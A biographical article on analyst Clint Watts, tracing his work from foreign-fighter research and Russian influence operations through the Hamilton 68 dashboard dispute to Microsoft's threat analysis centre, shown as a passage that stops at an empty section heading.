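# Clint Watts: A Career from West Point and the FBI to the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center

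## Army officer, FBI agent and terrorism researcher

Clint Watts is an American national-security analyst and the general manager of the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), a team that tracks attempts by states to sway opinion in other countries. According to the Council of Europe's *Clint Watts*, he previously served in the infantry, worked at the FBI and a research centre at West Point, and spent years consulting on terrorism. His book *Messing with the Enemy* appeared in 2018.

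An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or group to change what a foreign public believes or does, often while hiding who is behind it. Examples include a militant group issuing recruiting videos in English under its own name, and a government whose staff pose online as citizens of the country they want to sway. Attribution means judging, from technical and other evidence, who is behind an account, a video or an attack. Analysts' confidence in these judgements varies, and they often have to act before they are sure.

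| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Bachelor's degree, US Military Academy at West Point |
| 1995 to 2002 | Infantry officer, US Army |
| 2002 to 2003 | FBI special agent, for less than a year |
| 2005 | Master's degree, Middlebury Institute of International Studies, Monterey |
| 2005 to 2006 or 2007 | Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at West Point, where he was executive officer |
| 2006 or 2007 to about 2012 | Contract adviser to the FBI; projects for US Special Operations Command |
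| 2011 onward | Fellow of the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a Philadelphia think tank |
| 2022 onward | Microsoft, after it bought Miburo, the firm he had founded |

Short official biographies, such as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Clint Watts* (2017), give no dates for Watts's early posts, and the best evidence for them is his own recollection. In *Clint Watts Surviving in a World of Fake News*, an episode of the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show, he recalled applying to the FBI in August 2001, a month before the September 11 attacks, while he was still in the Army. The attacks sped up hiring, and the bureau took on about a thousand agents in a year and offered him a place. He worked on counterterrorism in Portland, Oregon, and the biographies put him on a Joint Terrorism Task Force, an FBI-led squad in which agents investigate terrorism alongside local police and officers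 from other agencies. He disliked the bureau and left within a year. In a 2018 interview with Dave Davies on NPR's *Fresh Air*, he described an organisation in tumult that was still chasing terrorists after the fact, as it did bank robbers.

Watts arrived at the CTC in 2005, the year he gives in *Messing with the Enemy*, but the exact date he left cannot be established. He told Harbinger that an FBI official visited some six months after he arrived and hired him to run training from West Point, and that he moved to FBI headquarters about a year later, in 2007. Davies put his return to the FBI in 2006, which fits this account if the training counts as the return. He returned as a contractor rather than an agent, so the "two FBI stints" of his book come to less than a year as an agent and about five years as an adviser. In War on the Rocks' *Clint Watts*, he jokes that his supporters, who find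 his career interesting, and his enemies, who think he can't hold down a job, are both correct.

### Foreign fighters and their paperwork

Most of his research in these years concerned foreign fighters, people who travel abroad to join a militant group. His main source was the Sinjar records, al-Qaeda files on recruits who had entered Iraq from Syria, which reached researchers through the CTC. Watts recoded the records and published three articles in *Small Wars Journal*. The first, *Beyond Iraq and Afghanistan* (Watts, 2008), acknowledged that the data showed little about the fighting inside Iraq but a good deal about who volunteers for such wars.

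Watts's second article, *Foreign Fighters* (2008), examined two competing models of how men joined. In one, al-Qaeda picks recruits and arranges their travel; in the other, young men recruit themselves and find their own way to the war. Both give the internet a role, as propaganda or as a travel guide. Watts found that neither model fitted well. According to a summary on Jihadica, a blog on jihadist movements, he found that al-Qaeda did little recruiting from the top in the Middle East and North Africa, the internet mattered less than people supposed, and returning veterans of earlier wars did much of the recruiting. A few cities supplied far more than their share of men. In the third article, quoted in Jihadica's *Weekend Reading* (2009), Watts recommended working through families, friends and mosques in those "flashpoint cities" rather than waiting for the recruits on the battlefield.

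He returned to the question in 2016 with much more data. The War on the Rocks article *Beyond Syria and Iraq, the Islamic State's HR Files Illuminate Dangerous Trends* compared six samples of foreign fighters, including the Sinjar files, detainee lists from Guantanamo Bay and Camp Bucca in Iraq, and 4,600 personnel records that the Islamic State had compiled in 2013 and 2014. Watts divided the number of fighters from each country by its number of Sunni Muslims. He argued that raw counts are misleading because populous countries nearly always top them, and that dividing by total population is also misleading because the recruits come from Sunni Muslims, a small minority in most of Europe.

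Tunisia ranked first on every measure. Belgium and Denmark stood out in Europe. North African recruitment had risen about 40-fold from the previous decade, and the European rate had risen about 600-fold.

Those multiples are uncertain because a rate calculated from a captured file depends on how much of the traffic the file recorded. The Sinjar papers covered only one route into Iraq in 2006 and 2007, so some of the 600-fold rise may reflect a bigger file. A bigger file would less easily explain the gap between the two regions, though Watts noted that the Sinjar papers over-represented North Africans, which would make their later growth look smaller than it was. On the other hand, several hundred of the Islamic State's records listed no country, and he guessed that most belonged to Europeans who hoped to go home unnoticed. If so, the true European rates might be two or three times higher.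 Anyone with the full records could check this from the telephone numbers.

Tunisia, the one hopeful democracy of the Arab Spring, fit poorly with a theory Watts had supported. The economist Alan Krueger had found that terrorists tend to come from countries with few political rights and civil liberties, and Watts had got the same result from the Sinjar data. His explanation was that the new state policed militants less effectively than the dictatorship had, and that the recruiters of the Iraq war were still active. One of them, "Abu Omar al Tunisi", appears throughout the Sinjar files. Libya and Yemen, by contrast, had sent many men to Iraq but showed flat rates for Syria, probably because would-be fighters now had wars at home. Analysts can thus use data on origins to help locate veterans and recruiters, but not to predict which war will open next, which strongly affects the flow of fighters.

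### The case for outliers

In January 2011 Watts ran a survey on his blog, Selected Wisdom, about what would follow if Osama bin Laden died. A little over 30 visitors answered, and he put the questions separately to 30 people with expertise in terrorism. Both groups leaned heavily towards "no change". He opened a longer survey on 27 April. Five days later American forces killed bin Laden, so Watts ran a third survey that morning. The second and third surveys drew 325 and 160 respondents.

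Watts published the results that December in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, with John E. Brennan (not the John O. Brennan who later ran the CIA). In *Hunting for Foxes*, they argued that when intelligence agencies fail, they usually already have the relevant facts, but analysts discard whatever does not fit the prevailing view. In one of their cases, American translators and analysts noticed in 1952 that Chinese and Soviet propaganda described communism differently, and some began to suspect a rift. Their colleagues stayed unconvinced until the two countries fought in 1969. Social pressure contributes to such failures. For example, the economist Robert Shiller, who foresaw the housing crash, recalled voicing his doubts "very gently" on a Federal Reserve advisory panel.

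As a remedy, Watts and Brennan looked for dissent by survey. They counted an answer as an outlier if 5 percent of respondents or fewer chose it, and classified respondents' backgrounds the same way. They adapted their labels from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's contrast between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many. They identified 14 "brown foxes", who had ordinary backgrounds but unusual views, and 13 "red foxes", who were unusual in both respects.

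An agency could do the same with its own staff. It would poll everyone who works on a question, have an independent arbiter vet the rare answers, and compare how opinion is divided with how effort is divided. Suppose nearly every analyst on Iraq in 2002 worked on the assumption that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, while 5 percent privately doubted it. A manager would then move some staff and intelligence collection to the alternative view, and would fill the new team with the doubters, since believers would try to disprove it.

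This is a sensible hedge that takes little effort, but the article doesn't test whether the foxes were right. Watts and Brennan showed that the foxes' answers differed from everyone else's, which follows from how they chose the foxes. They conceded that one experiment could not settle which outliers deserve attention. Their best example gives some support to both the outliers and the crowd. Only five of 130 respondents named Sayf al-Adel as fit to lead al-Qaeda, and he did become interim leader, but the permanent job went to Ayman al-Zawahiri, the crowd's choice.

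### Omar Hammami on Twitter

The blog also brought Watts into contact with the people he was studying. Omar Hammami, from Daphne, Alabama, had joined the Somali group al-Shabaab in 2006 and became known for rapping about jihad on YouTube. In March 2012 he posted a video saying that his own comrades might be trying to kill him. Within days, Watts and Lebovich (2012) weighed the possible reasons in *Hammami's Plight Amidst al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda's Game of Thrones*. Watts then used Hammami's rambling online autobiography to write a blog post giving six reasons not to join al-Shabaab, including illness and the prospect of being murdered by one's own boss. J.M. Berger, an extremism researcher who was exchanging private messages with Hammami, called Watts to tell him that Hammami read his work.

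Direct contact between Watts and Hammami began in January 2013. Hammami certainly talked to American analysts on Twitter, since Berger described his own exchanges with him in a passage carried by The Dish (2013), Andrew Sullivan's blog. The detailed account of Hammami's exchanges with Watts comes from Watts himself. It was also unclear who was writing the messages. Watts at first thought they came from Hammami or a close associate, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of an American Jihadi* includes a claim by a self-described "PR rep" to run an affiliated Twitter account.

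By Watts's account, other people tried to talk Hammami out of violence, but Watts did not. He chatted about football, television and growing up in America, because FBI training had taught him to build rapport before asking for anything. He mainly wanted to reach potential recruits. Every complaint Hammami made, in English and to an American, damaged al-Shabaab's image more than a government warning could, and Hammami kept talking because he craved the attention. Watts wrote under his own name throughout, unlike the people behind the covert operations he later investigated.

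Watts told Davies that he did not know whether it had worked. He hoped he had put someone off going to Somalia, but added that the same person might have gone to Syria instead. Roggio (2013), in the *Long War Journal*, disagreed with his reading of the quarrel and thought it was probably personal, as there were no other credible reports of foreign fighters falling out with al-Shabaab. Later events favoured Watts's reading, since the group killed Hammami that year and also Ibrahim Afghani, a veteran who had appealed to al-Qaeda's leader to remove al-Shabaab's chief.

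### The Islamic State forecast

Watts remembered Hammami's remark that a "broad-based jihad" would come after al-Qaeda. The biography on The Common Good's *Clint Watts* page credits him with using his tracking of foreign fighters to predict the rise of the Islamic State over al-Qaeda in 2014. The claim can be checked against the reasoning Watts published on the FPRI website on 20 February and 22 March of that year. The group, then called ISIS, had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, and al-Qaeda had just disowned it.

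In *Jihadi Competition After al Qaeda Hegemony*, a February 2014 post for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Watts described two generations of jihadists. The older men had bonded with bin Laden in Afghanistan in the 1980s. The younger ones had fought in Iraq after 2003, had often been held in the same prisons there, and had never met al-Qaeda's leaders. Watts used the Sinjar data to guess where loyalties would shift, and expected militants in Tunisia and Libya to lean towards ISIS.

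A month later, Watts's *ISIS's Rise After al Qaeda's House of Cards* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2014) laid out three scenarios: ISIS replaces al-Qaeda as leader of the global movement, the two fight on, or the movement breaks into regional groups. He thought the third was the least likely in the near term and favored the first over the second by 60–40. He wrote that ISIS could replace al-Qaeda in as little as one to two months.

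ISIS took Mosul in June and declared a caliphate. Watts's forecast was public and early, and its timing was close, but it was modest. He gave odds of only 60–40, and he was writing after groups had begun to change sides, faster than he had expected. He had also named the defection of Nasir al-Wuhayshi, head of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, as the tipping point, but that branch stayed loyal and the capture of Mosul tipped the balance instead. In *The War between ISIS and al-Qaeda for Supremacy of the Global Jihadist Movement*, written after Mosul fell, Zelin gave ISIS the advantage but considered the contest still under way.

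His later forecasts were mixed. In *Assessing the Terrorist Threat 13 Years after 9/11*, Watts (2014) correctly predicted that ISIS followers would carry out simple shootings in the West. He also predicted that al-Qaeda would return to spectacular attacks to regain its place, but Hamming (2017), in *Jihadi Competition and Political Preferences*, counted one al-Qaeda attack in the West since 2014, compared with as many as 38 that ISIS had organised or claimed. Watts wondered in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *One year later, ISIS overtakes al Qaeda* (2015) whether al-Qaeda would last until the end of the year, which it did.

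In April 2016, after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, Watts testified to the Senate homeland security committee about the Islamic State. In June, he gave a House subcommittee a statement on the Orlando nightclub shooting and the difference between attacks the group directed and those it only inspired. By then he was also studying Russian propaganda. CNN reported that after hostile accounts attacked him over a 2014 article about Syria's president, he and two colleagues began studying the Russian propaganda effort around those accounts.

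## Russian influence online, the Senate testimony and Hamilton 68

The 2014 article was mainly about a Syrian rebel group, Ahrar al-Sham, rather than Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Michael Doran, William McCants and Watts published it in *Foreign Affairs*, and Brookings' *The Good and Bad of Syria's Ahrar al-Sham* reproduces the text. A leading member of the group had just publicly praised bin Laden. The three still advised the United States against designating the group a terrorist organisation, because it was fighting ISIS and its leader had never endorsed global jihad.

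Watts described the reaction in *Disinformation* (Watts, 2017), his written statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Hecklers who appeared to be English-speaking Europeans and Americans attacked him over his stance on Assad, and their aggression, biographies and timing looked unnatural to him. He told PBS's FRONTLINE in August 2018 that extremists usually argue for a while and move on. These accounts kept going and posted the same links at about the same time from what looked like different parts of the Western world. J.M. Berger and Andrew Weisburd, who had worked with him on terrorists' use of social media, had noticed the same pattern.

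Later accounts have muddled the order of events, but the dated articles and Watts's statement settle most of it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2014 | *Foreign Affairs* article appears; hostile accounts follow |
| March 2014 | The three analysts notice bots promoting a White House petition to give Alaska back to Russia |
| 26 October 2015 | Watts mentions fake pro-Russian accounts in an FPRI post |
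| November 2015 | The FBI tells FPRI that a cyber attack had targeted Watts |
| 6 November 2016 | "Trolling for Trump" appears |
| 30 March 2017 | Watts testifies to the Senate Intelligence Committee |
| August 2017 | Hamilton 68 goes online |

CNN reported that the attack on Watts followed a post about this research. His statement gives the date of the FBI's visit but not of the attack, which may have come before the post. The FBI did not say who was responsible. Watts told FRONTLINE that he first wrote about the accounts in September 2015, but *Russia returns as al Qaeda and the Islamic State's 'Far Enemy'* (2015) came out in late October. The post was about jihadists' hostility to Russia, with only a passage on the fake accounts.

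### Active measures and "Trolling for Trump"

Active measures was the Soviet term for covert political influence such as forgeries, planted stories and front groups. In *Trolling for Trump*, Weisburd, Watts and Berger (2016) argued that Russia had revived the practice on social media, where its operatives no longer had to enter the target country. They also covered open propaganda, because the covert accounts draw on it, and sorted the channels by how plainly they belonged to the state. "White" outlets such as RT and Sputnik are openly Russian and carry mostly true news. "Gray" ones, including conspiracy sites and WikiLeaks, repeat or supply useful material, and the people who run them may not know they are helping Russia. Hidden, or "black", activity involves hackers who steal emails, honeypots who befriend a target and may send a malicious link, and hecklers who harass critics.

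The three had monitored more than 7,000 accounts over 30 months and had sometimes engaged with them directly. They started with the accounts that attacked Assad's critics and traced their contacts. These included dozens of supposed young women eager to talk politics, who were linked to the Syrian Electronic Army, a pro-Assad hacking group. Tracing further, they found networks tied to Iran and Russia, many of which courted American militias, white nationalists and anarchists. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that Russia was helping Donald Trump's campaign but mainly wanted a divided electorate and a weak president, whoever won.

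Watts told FRONTLINE that he pushed to publish a week before the vote, when the race looked even, because people would later take the findings for a political stunt. The article drew little attention until several weeks after the election.

Data of this kind is best at showing coordination. On 30 July 2016, according to Watts's statement, RT and Sputnik simultaneously ran false stories that terrorists were overrunning the American airbase at Incirlik in Turkey. Within 78 minutes, more than 4,000 tweets about it linked back to accounts the analysts already followed. In reality there was a small protest at the gate, and the base had tightened security for a visit by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The most common words in the English-language profiles included "God", "Trump", "Family" and "Constitution". Watts later said that the operators chose such words to blend in with American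 conservatives. Real American conservatives use them too, so a profile alone can't show whether an account is fake.

The accounts' origin is harder to establish. Weisburd and colleagues relied chiefly on how closely the accounts' messages matched RT and Sputnik, though a sincere admirer of Russia would also post RT's stories soon after they appeared. They acknowledged that the network mixed Russian-controlled accounts with "useful idiots" and innocent bystanders, but did not say how many accounts were in each group or publish the list. They also cited a Google warning about "government backed attackers", in which Google named no government, and a security firm's attribution of the theft of Democratic Party emails, which concerned hackers rather than Twitter accounts. In January 2017 American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had interfered in the election. Their finding confirmed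 that a campaign existed, but did not link any particular account to it.

A count of tweets doesn't measure how many Americans read them or whether they changed anyone's mind. The article's claim of "unprecedented success in poisoning America's body politic" therefore went well beyond its evidence. Its claim that such activity *could* tip a close election was more defensible.

### Testimony to the Senate

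On 30 March 2017 Watts described the stages of the campaign to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In 2014 he and his colleagues had watched the accounts promote Russian foreign policy. From late that year the accounts turned to disputes within the United States, such as the rumour that the Jade Helm military exercise was cover for martial law. Around the end of 2015 they took up the presidential election, and in the summer of 2016 they gained new material from stolen emails. Many of the accounts from the Incirlik episode had since moved on to European elections.

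He also listed seven features of the method. Russia picks close contests, seeks out receptive audiences, starts long before the vote, and tests many messages to see which catch on. It adds hacked material, uses automated accounts to drown out other views, and changes sides when a candidate stops being useful.

Senator James Lankford asked why Putin had thought he could get away with it this time. In the committee's transcript, *Disinformation* (2017), Watts replied that active measures had worked partly because "the Commander-in-Chief has used Russian active measures at times against his opponents". He noted that Paul Manafort, then Trump's campaign chairman, had cited the Incirlik story on CNN two weeks after it appeared, and that Trump had cited what looked like a false Sputnik story in October. These examples support the claim that the campaign repeated Russian falsehoods. Watts's other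 examples, including Trump's claims about voter fraud and Barack Obama's citizenship, support it less well because Americans had been making such claims for years without Russian help. Watts's second reason, which applies whoever the candidate is, was that Russia could now reach American voters without sending agents and could plausibly deny doing so.

Watts told the senators that he was a counterterrorism specialist, not the foremost expert on Russia, and that he had come to active measures "mostly because active measures came after me". He was confident about what he could see online but more speculative about the rest, including his hypothesis that Russian intelligence was funding English-language conspiracy sites in Eastern Europe. He also urged the committee to "follow the trail of dead Russians", saying that several people tied to the investigation had died in the previous three months,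 but he did not name any of them in that answer.

Watts recommended a limited role for the government. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security would each run a website rebutting false Russian claims, and the FBI would quickly work out what hackers had taken and help victims disclose it first. He also wanted large news organisations and social media companies to agree not to report stolen material that served a Russian campaign. Such an agreement would have been hard to keep, since leaked emails can be both genuine and newsworthy. Watts accepted that outlets would lose some of their audience to fringe sites.

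He also proposed an independent body, funded by social media companies, to rate news outlets for accuracy and orientation. The score would appear beside each link like a nutrition label. In his written statement he called Facebook's tagging of false stories "a noble effort" that other companies should join, but he told the senators that day that attempts to rule on what was fake would fail and infringe free speech. Rating outlets over time would avoid a ruling on each story, but the body would still have to decide what counts as accurate.

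Watts addressed three more Senate committees over the next ten months. He testified to the Armed Services Committee on 27 April 2017 and to a Judiciary subcommittee that October. The Daily Beast published his April statement as *Inside Russia's Fake News Playbook* (Watts, 2017). On 17 January 2018 he joined witnesses from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Terrorism and Social Media* (2018). He said there that social bots, which are accounts run by software, did far more harm than good and were "a direct threat to democracy" when authoritarians used them. *Wired* carried the remark, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute reposted it.

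His book *Messing with the Enemy*, published the same year, argues that terrorists and then Russia exploited the same weakness in how people use social media, which Watts calls the preference bubble. People form these bubbles by befriending those who agree with them, clicking on what they like and blocking what annoys them. An outsider who infiltrates the group can repeat what it already believes, and members trust the message because it seems to come from a friend. Those who doubt it keep quiet for fear of losing their place in the group, so the rest assume that everyone agrees. Watts told FRONTLINE that he began to suspect this when his 2011 surveys showed counterterrorism experts herding together while outliers predicted some events better, though his article with Brennan had not tested that.

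### What Hamilton 68 measured

In August 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), which the German Marshall Fund of the United States had founded that year, launched the Hamilton 68 dashboard. Watts was a non-resident fellow at the ASD. In a Politico article excerpted in Kyiv Post's *Here's what Russia's propaganda network wants you to read*, Berger described the dashboard as a collaboration between himself, Watts, Weisburd, Jonathon Morgan and the Fund. The techniques for choosing accounts came largely from Berger and Morgan, who had used similar ones to study ISIS supporters on Twitter.

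Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains how they chose 600 accounts from three networks, each of which had thousands of members:

- People who promoted disinformation in step with RT and Sputnik. The team removed those who had merely come across a story and passed it on.
- Openly pro-Russian users and the interconnected followers who tweeted the same themes.
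- Apparent bots that boosted other accounts in these circles. One clue was an account with only 5,000 or 10,000 followers that ranked among a network's top ten influencers, alongside accounts with 100,000 or more.

They then scored each account on how much it interacted with others in its network and the extent to which its contacts were inside the network rather than outside. A high score meant that an account resembled those the team had started with, not that the Russian government ran it. ASD acknowledged that the list included enthusiasts with no link to the government and people who might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network. It estimated that the list was at least 98 percent accurate, leaving up to 12 accounts that "may not be relevant". The figure referred to relevance to Russian influence, a much looser test than Russian control.

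The dashboard displayed the hashtags, topics and links that these accounts had tweeted most over 48 hours, and those whose use had risen by the largest percentage. It did not compare this activity with the rest of Twitter. If the 600 accounts used a hashtag ten times one day and a hundred times the next, it would rise sharply on the trending list, even if a million other people had made it popular.

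ASD kept the list secret because exposed operators would change their behaviour or open new accounts, making the dashboard useless. It also did not want to name anyone wrongly. *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, a later clarification, added that publicly linking unwitting people to disinformation would be unethical. These are good reasons, but the secrecy left outsiders with no way to check the list.

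### What its makers claimed and what the press reported

Hamilton 68's creators described it more carefully in their methodology than in their publicity. In Politico, Berger wrote that the dashboard showed the output of "Russian Influence Operations on Twitter". InfluenceWatch, a site critical of ASD, quoted a launch announcement in which the group promised to help people "detect active disinformation or attack campaigns as soon as they begin". Townhall, a conservative outlet, described a television clip in which Watts said that his team "tracked Russian accounts" and agreed that "Russian bots" were spreading disinformation.

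The methodology, by contrast, warned that third parties had probably written most of the content and that it was "NOT CORRECT" to describe the linked sites as Russian propaganda. In a clarification about six months after the launch, ASD wrote that the dashboard did not "track bots", that the network had no single controller, and that a hashtag's appearance did not mean Russia had started it or made it popular. ASD still described what it tracked as the output of "Kremlin-oriented influence operations", although that label hardly fits posts by Americans who share RT's stories because they like them.

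Much of the press dropped the qualifications. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, *Newsweek* reported that Hamilton 68 had called a campaign against Senator Al Franken "officially a Russian intelligence operation", but the project denied saying this. A CNN commentator quoted by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation described the dashboard as "a project that tracks Russian bots" and said it had found them rallying behind the television host Laura Ingraham. *Mother Jones* began one story with "Here's what Russian trolls are promoting today". Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair* counted it among at least 14 *Mother Jones* stories that used the dashboard.

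Watts had encouraged some of this. In September 2017 he told the *New York Times* that Facebook and Twitter had a "bot cancer" and that bots had spread since the election, in remarks the Foreign Policy Research Institute reposted. By early 2018, Racket News noted, he was saying "I'm not convinced on this bot thing." He called the story overdone, said that some of the accounts belonged to people who sincerely wanted to promote Russia, and thought that WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, had far more impact than bots repeating his posts. When the host of NBC's *Meet the Press* asked on 11 February whether Americans were blaming Russian bots too much, Watts answered, "Yeah, Americans are doing active measures to each other now," according to a transcript in Daily Kos' *Clint Watts on MTP today says Nunes is doing Russia's Work*.

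His emphasis had changed less than a month after his warning to the Commerce Committee. He was questioning how much bots mattered and how reporters used the dashboard, but not how his colleagues had chosen the accounts.

### The Twitter emails

The journalist Matt Taibbi reopened the dispute on 27 January 2023 with *Move Over, Jayson Blair*, one of the "Twitter Files" articles based on the company's internal documents. In late 2017 Twitter's staff had reconstructed the secret list from the dashboard's requests for data. They found 644 accounts, 86 percent of them in English. Only 36 had registered in Russia, and many of those had ties to RT. Between a fifth and a third of the accounts were spammy or nearly inactive. Most of the others belonged to what the staff called "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain.

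Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, wrote that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots". He wanted to tell ASD that Twitter would publish the list if ASD did not, but colleagues advised caution. One of them, Carlos Monje, who had been Twitter's witness beside Watts at the Commerce hearing, wrote that he was frustrated at not criticising Hamilton 68 more publicly. The people on the list whom Taibbi contacted, including a Chicago lawyer, the left-wing editor Joe Lauria and a 73-year-old who spent winters in Florida, were angry or baffled.

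Where an account was registered proves little by itself, because a Russian operator posing as an American would try to hide their location. One example in FRONTLINE's interview with Watts is @TEN_GOP, which impersonated the Tennessee Republican Party. But Twitter could see far more about its users than the dashboard's makers could, and its staff judged that the accounts on the list were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". This is strong evidence that many of the people on the list were ordinary users, and that anyone who called the whole list Russian bots was wrong.

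Taibbi went further and called the project a scam, saying Hamilton 68 "simply collected a handful of mostly real, mostly American accounts". The emails don't show that anyone intended to deceive, and ASD had written in 2017 that not all the accounts were under Russian control. Taibbi also called the dashboard Watts's "brainchild", which overstates Watts's role, since others largely designed the method.

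Taibbi wrote in *Responding to Hamilton 68* that he had asked ASD and the German Marshall Fund for comment days earlier and heard nothing. He had also approached Watts, who did not answer. ASD responded after publication with a *Fact Sheet*, arguing that critics had ignored its methodology, that some of the supposedly ordinary people had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often promoted, and that ASD had never shared the names. It added that the accounts' main subjects on almost every day were Ukraine, Russia and Syria. That counts against Roth's view that the dashboard merely relabelled conservative conversation as Russian, but it doesn't show that any given person on the list belonged to an influence operation.

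ASD also defended its work on #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign in early 2018 to publish a Republican memo about the Russia investigation. Twitter's later data included more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts that the company linked to foreign operations. These mentions rebut the claim of no foreign involvement, but ASD itself had described the Russian-linked share at the time as "a very, very small percentage".

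The reply was weakest on how the team had checked the list. ASD wrote in 2023 that it "did not individually review or verify all accounts", because it was interested in the network as a whole. But ASD had written in its methodology that "we also manually reviewed the final list", and in 2018 it cited that review as a reason to trust the results. Both statements can be true if the review was a quick search for obvious errors, but readers in 2018 would have expected something more thorough.

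ASD retired the dashboard in December 2018, partly because of its talks with Roth's team. The replacement, Hamilton 2.0, tracks only official and state-backed accounts, so ASD can name them publicly.

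## Miburo, its sale to Microsoft and the running of MTAC

Watts had been running his own firm, Miburo Solutions, for at least five years when ASD retired the dashboard. Accounts date its founding to 2011, 2012 or January 2013, around the time his contract work for the FBI ended. Miburo trained and advised police, military and intelligence clients, and later turned to research on propaganda. By 2022 its analysts were tracing state and extremist campaigns in 16 languages.

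Microsoft announced on 14 June 2022 that it would buy Miburo and completed the purchase on 1 July, without disclosing a price. Microsoft already tracked hackers who worked for governments. Those governments often combine hacking with propaganda, for example by stealing emails and then publicising them through fake accounts. Microsoft wanted Miburo's analysts to study the propaganda and connect it to the hacking.

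The sale also gave Watts access to better evidence. His earlier research on Russia had relied mainly on public Twitter activity. Microsoft runs email and other services that government hackers attack, so its staff can see some phishing messages and failed logins that outside researchers can't.

### How the team works

Miburo's staff joined Microsoft's Customer Security and Trust organisation, where their team became the Digital Threat Analysis Center (DTAC). Microsoft still used that name in February 2023 but had changed it to MTAC by November, when the team published its first report on the 2024 election.

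MTAC works closely with the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), which supplies technical findings about break-ins. According to Microsoft, MTAC adds geopolitical context to these findings, such as what a government might want from a hack. It also tracks influence campaigns that involve no hacking.

Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. "Sandstorm" means Iran, "Blizzard" Russia and "Typhoon" China. "Flood" marks an influence operation from any country; Ruza Flood, for example, is Russian and Taizi Flood is Chinese. "Storm" followed by four digits is a temporary label for a new or developing group, which Microsoft replaces once it is highly confident of the group's origin or identity, according to CRN's *Microsoft Gives Criminal Hackers New Names Like 'Pistachio Tempest'*. Rybar, a Russian military blogging collective, was Storm-1841 in MTAC's August 2024 report and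 Volga Flood by October. Microsoft sometimes links a group to a country while it still has a Storm number, as it did in April 2024 when it called Storm-1516 "Russia-affiliated".

Microsoft's *Iran responsible for Charlie Hebdo attacks* (2023) shows in some detail how the team attributes an operation. The French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo had invited cartoons ridiculing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In early January 2023 an unknown group calling itself "Holy Souls" claimed to have stolen the personal details of more than 200,000 of the magazine's customers, and offered to sell them for 20 bitcoin, then about $340,000. It released a sample, which the newspaper *Le Monde* verified with several of the victims.

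Dozens of French-language Twitter accounts then promoted the hack, posting identical screenshots of a defaced website before there was any substantial reporting of the attack. A few hours later, two more accounts impersonating a technology executive and an editor at the magazine began posting pictures of the stolen data. Microsoft attributed the operation to an Iranian group it then called Neptunium and now calls Cotton Sandstorm.

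The timing is good evidence that the people behind the accounts were working with the hackers. The published evidence of Iran's involvement is weaker. Microsoft pointed to methods that Iranian groups had used before, including inventing an activist group, impersonating authorities and writing posts with mistakes that native speakers would notice. But the FBI had described the same methods in a notice three months earlier, and anyone who read it could have copied them. Iran's government had a clear motive and was publicly protesting about the cartoons that week, although its sympathisers may have been just as angry. Microsoft said it had relied on "a larger set of intelligence", which it did not publish, and on a framework adapted from a 2022 guide by James Pamment and Victoria Smith.

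### How Storm-1516 reaches American readers

In April 2024 MTAC was following at least 70 sets of Russia-linked activity. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) singled out Storm-1516 as a group that had succeeded in getting its stories to Americans. These stories attacked Ukraine, and appeared in languages including English, French, Arabic and Finnish. The group typically works as follows:

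1. Someone posing as a whistleblower or citizen journalist makes an accusation in a video, which the group uploads to a channel created for the purpose.
2. Websites that the group runs or works with report the accusation as news. They look unconnected to one another. Some are based in the Middle East and Africa, while others have American-sounding names such as DC Weekly and the misspelt Miami Chronical.
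3. Russian officials, expatriates and sympathisers share the reports.
4. After days or weeks, Americans repeat the story, probably without knowing where it came from.

At the last stage, an American may see the story in what looks like a local newspaper and find other sites reporting it too. Few people would trace it back to a video channel with no history.

Storm-1516 turned from Ukraine to the American election in late April. One of its videos showed supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, and another claimed that the CIA had told a Ukrainian troll farm to disrupt the vote. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) traced how a later story spread. In a video on 25 September, a man posing as a park ranger claimed that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had killed an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. The YouTube channel that carried the video had uploaded nothing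 else. An RT correspondent then shared the story and linked to a website that had featured in earlier Storm-1516 operations, and the site linked to the video. Microsoft found the video scripted and unconvincing, but thought the group was good at backing sensational claims with superficial evidence.

Outsiders could check most of that chain, but they could not easily establish who commissioned the video. RT's staff might share a story that suits Russia without having helped to make it, a problem that also affected Hamilton 68. The reused website is better evidence because it ties the new story to earlier ones, but it still doesn't identify the people in charge. In its April report, Microsoft simply stated that the group was affiliated with Russia. It also wrote that the most prolific Russian groups now had ties to the country's presidential administration, whereas in 2016 the main actors were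 the intelligence services and the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg. That would be an important change from the campaign Watts described to the Senate, but the report gave readers no way to test the claim.

According to Microsoft, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, confirmed Microsoft's finding that Storm-1516 had staged a video accusing Harris of a hit-and-run. Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the group was behind another video, which accused Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of sexual assault.

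Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduced a paper by Clemson University researchers who followed the group's invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, through social media and into Google searches. The researchers measured whether the stories changed what people talked about, which is easier to observe than a change in their beliefs.

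### Iran and the 2024 election

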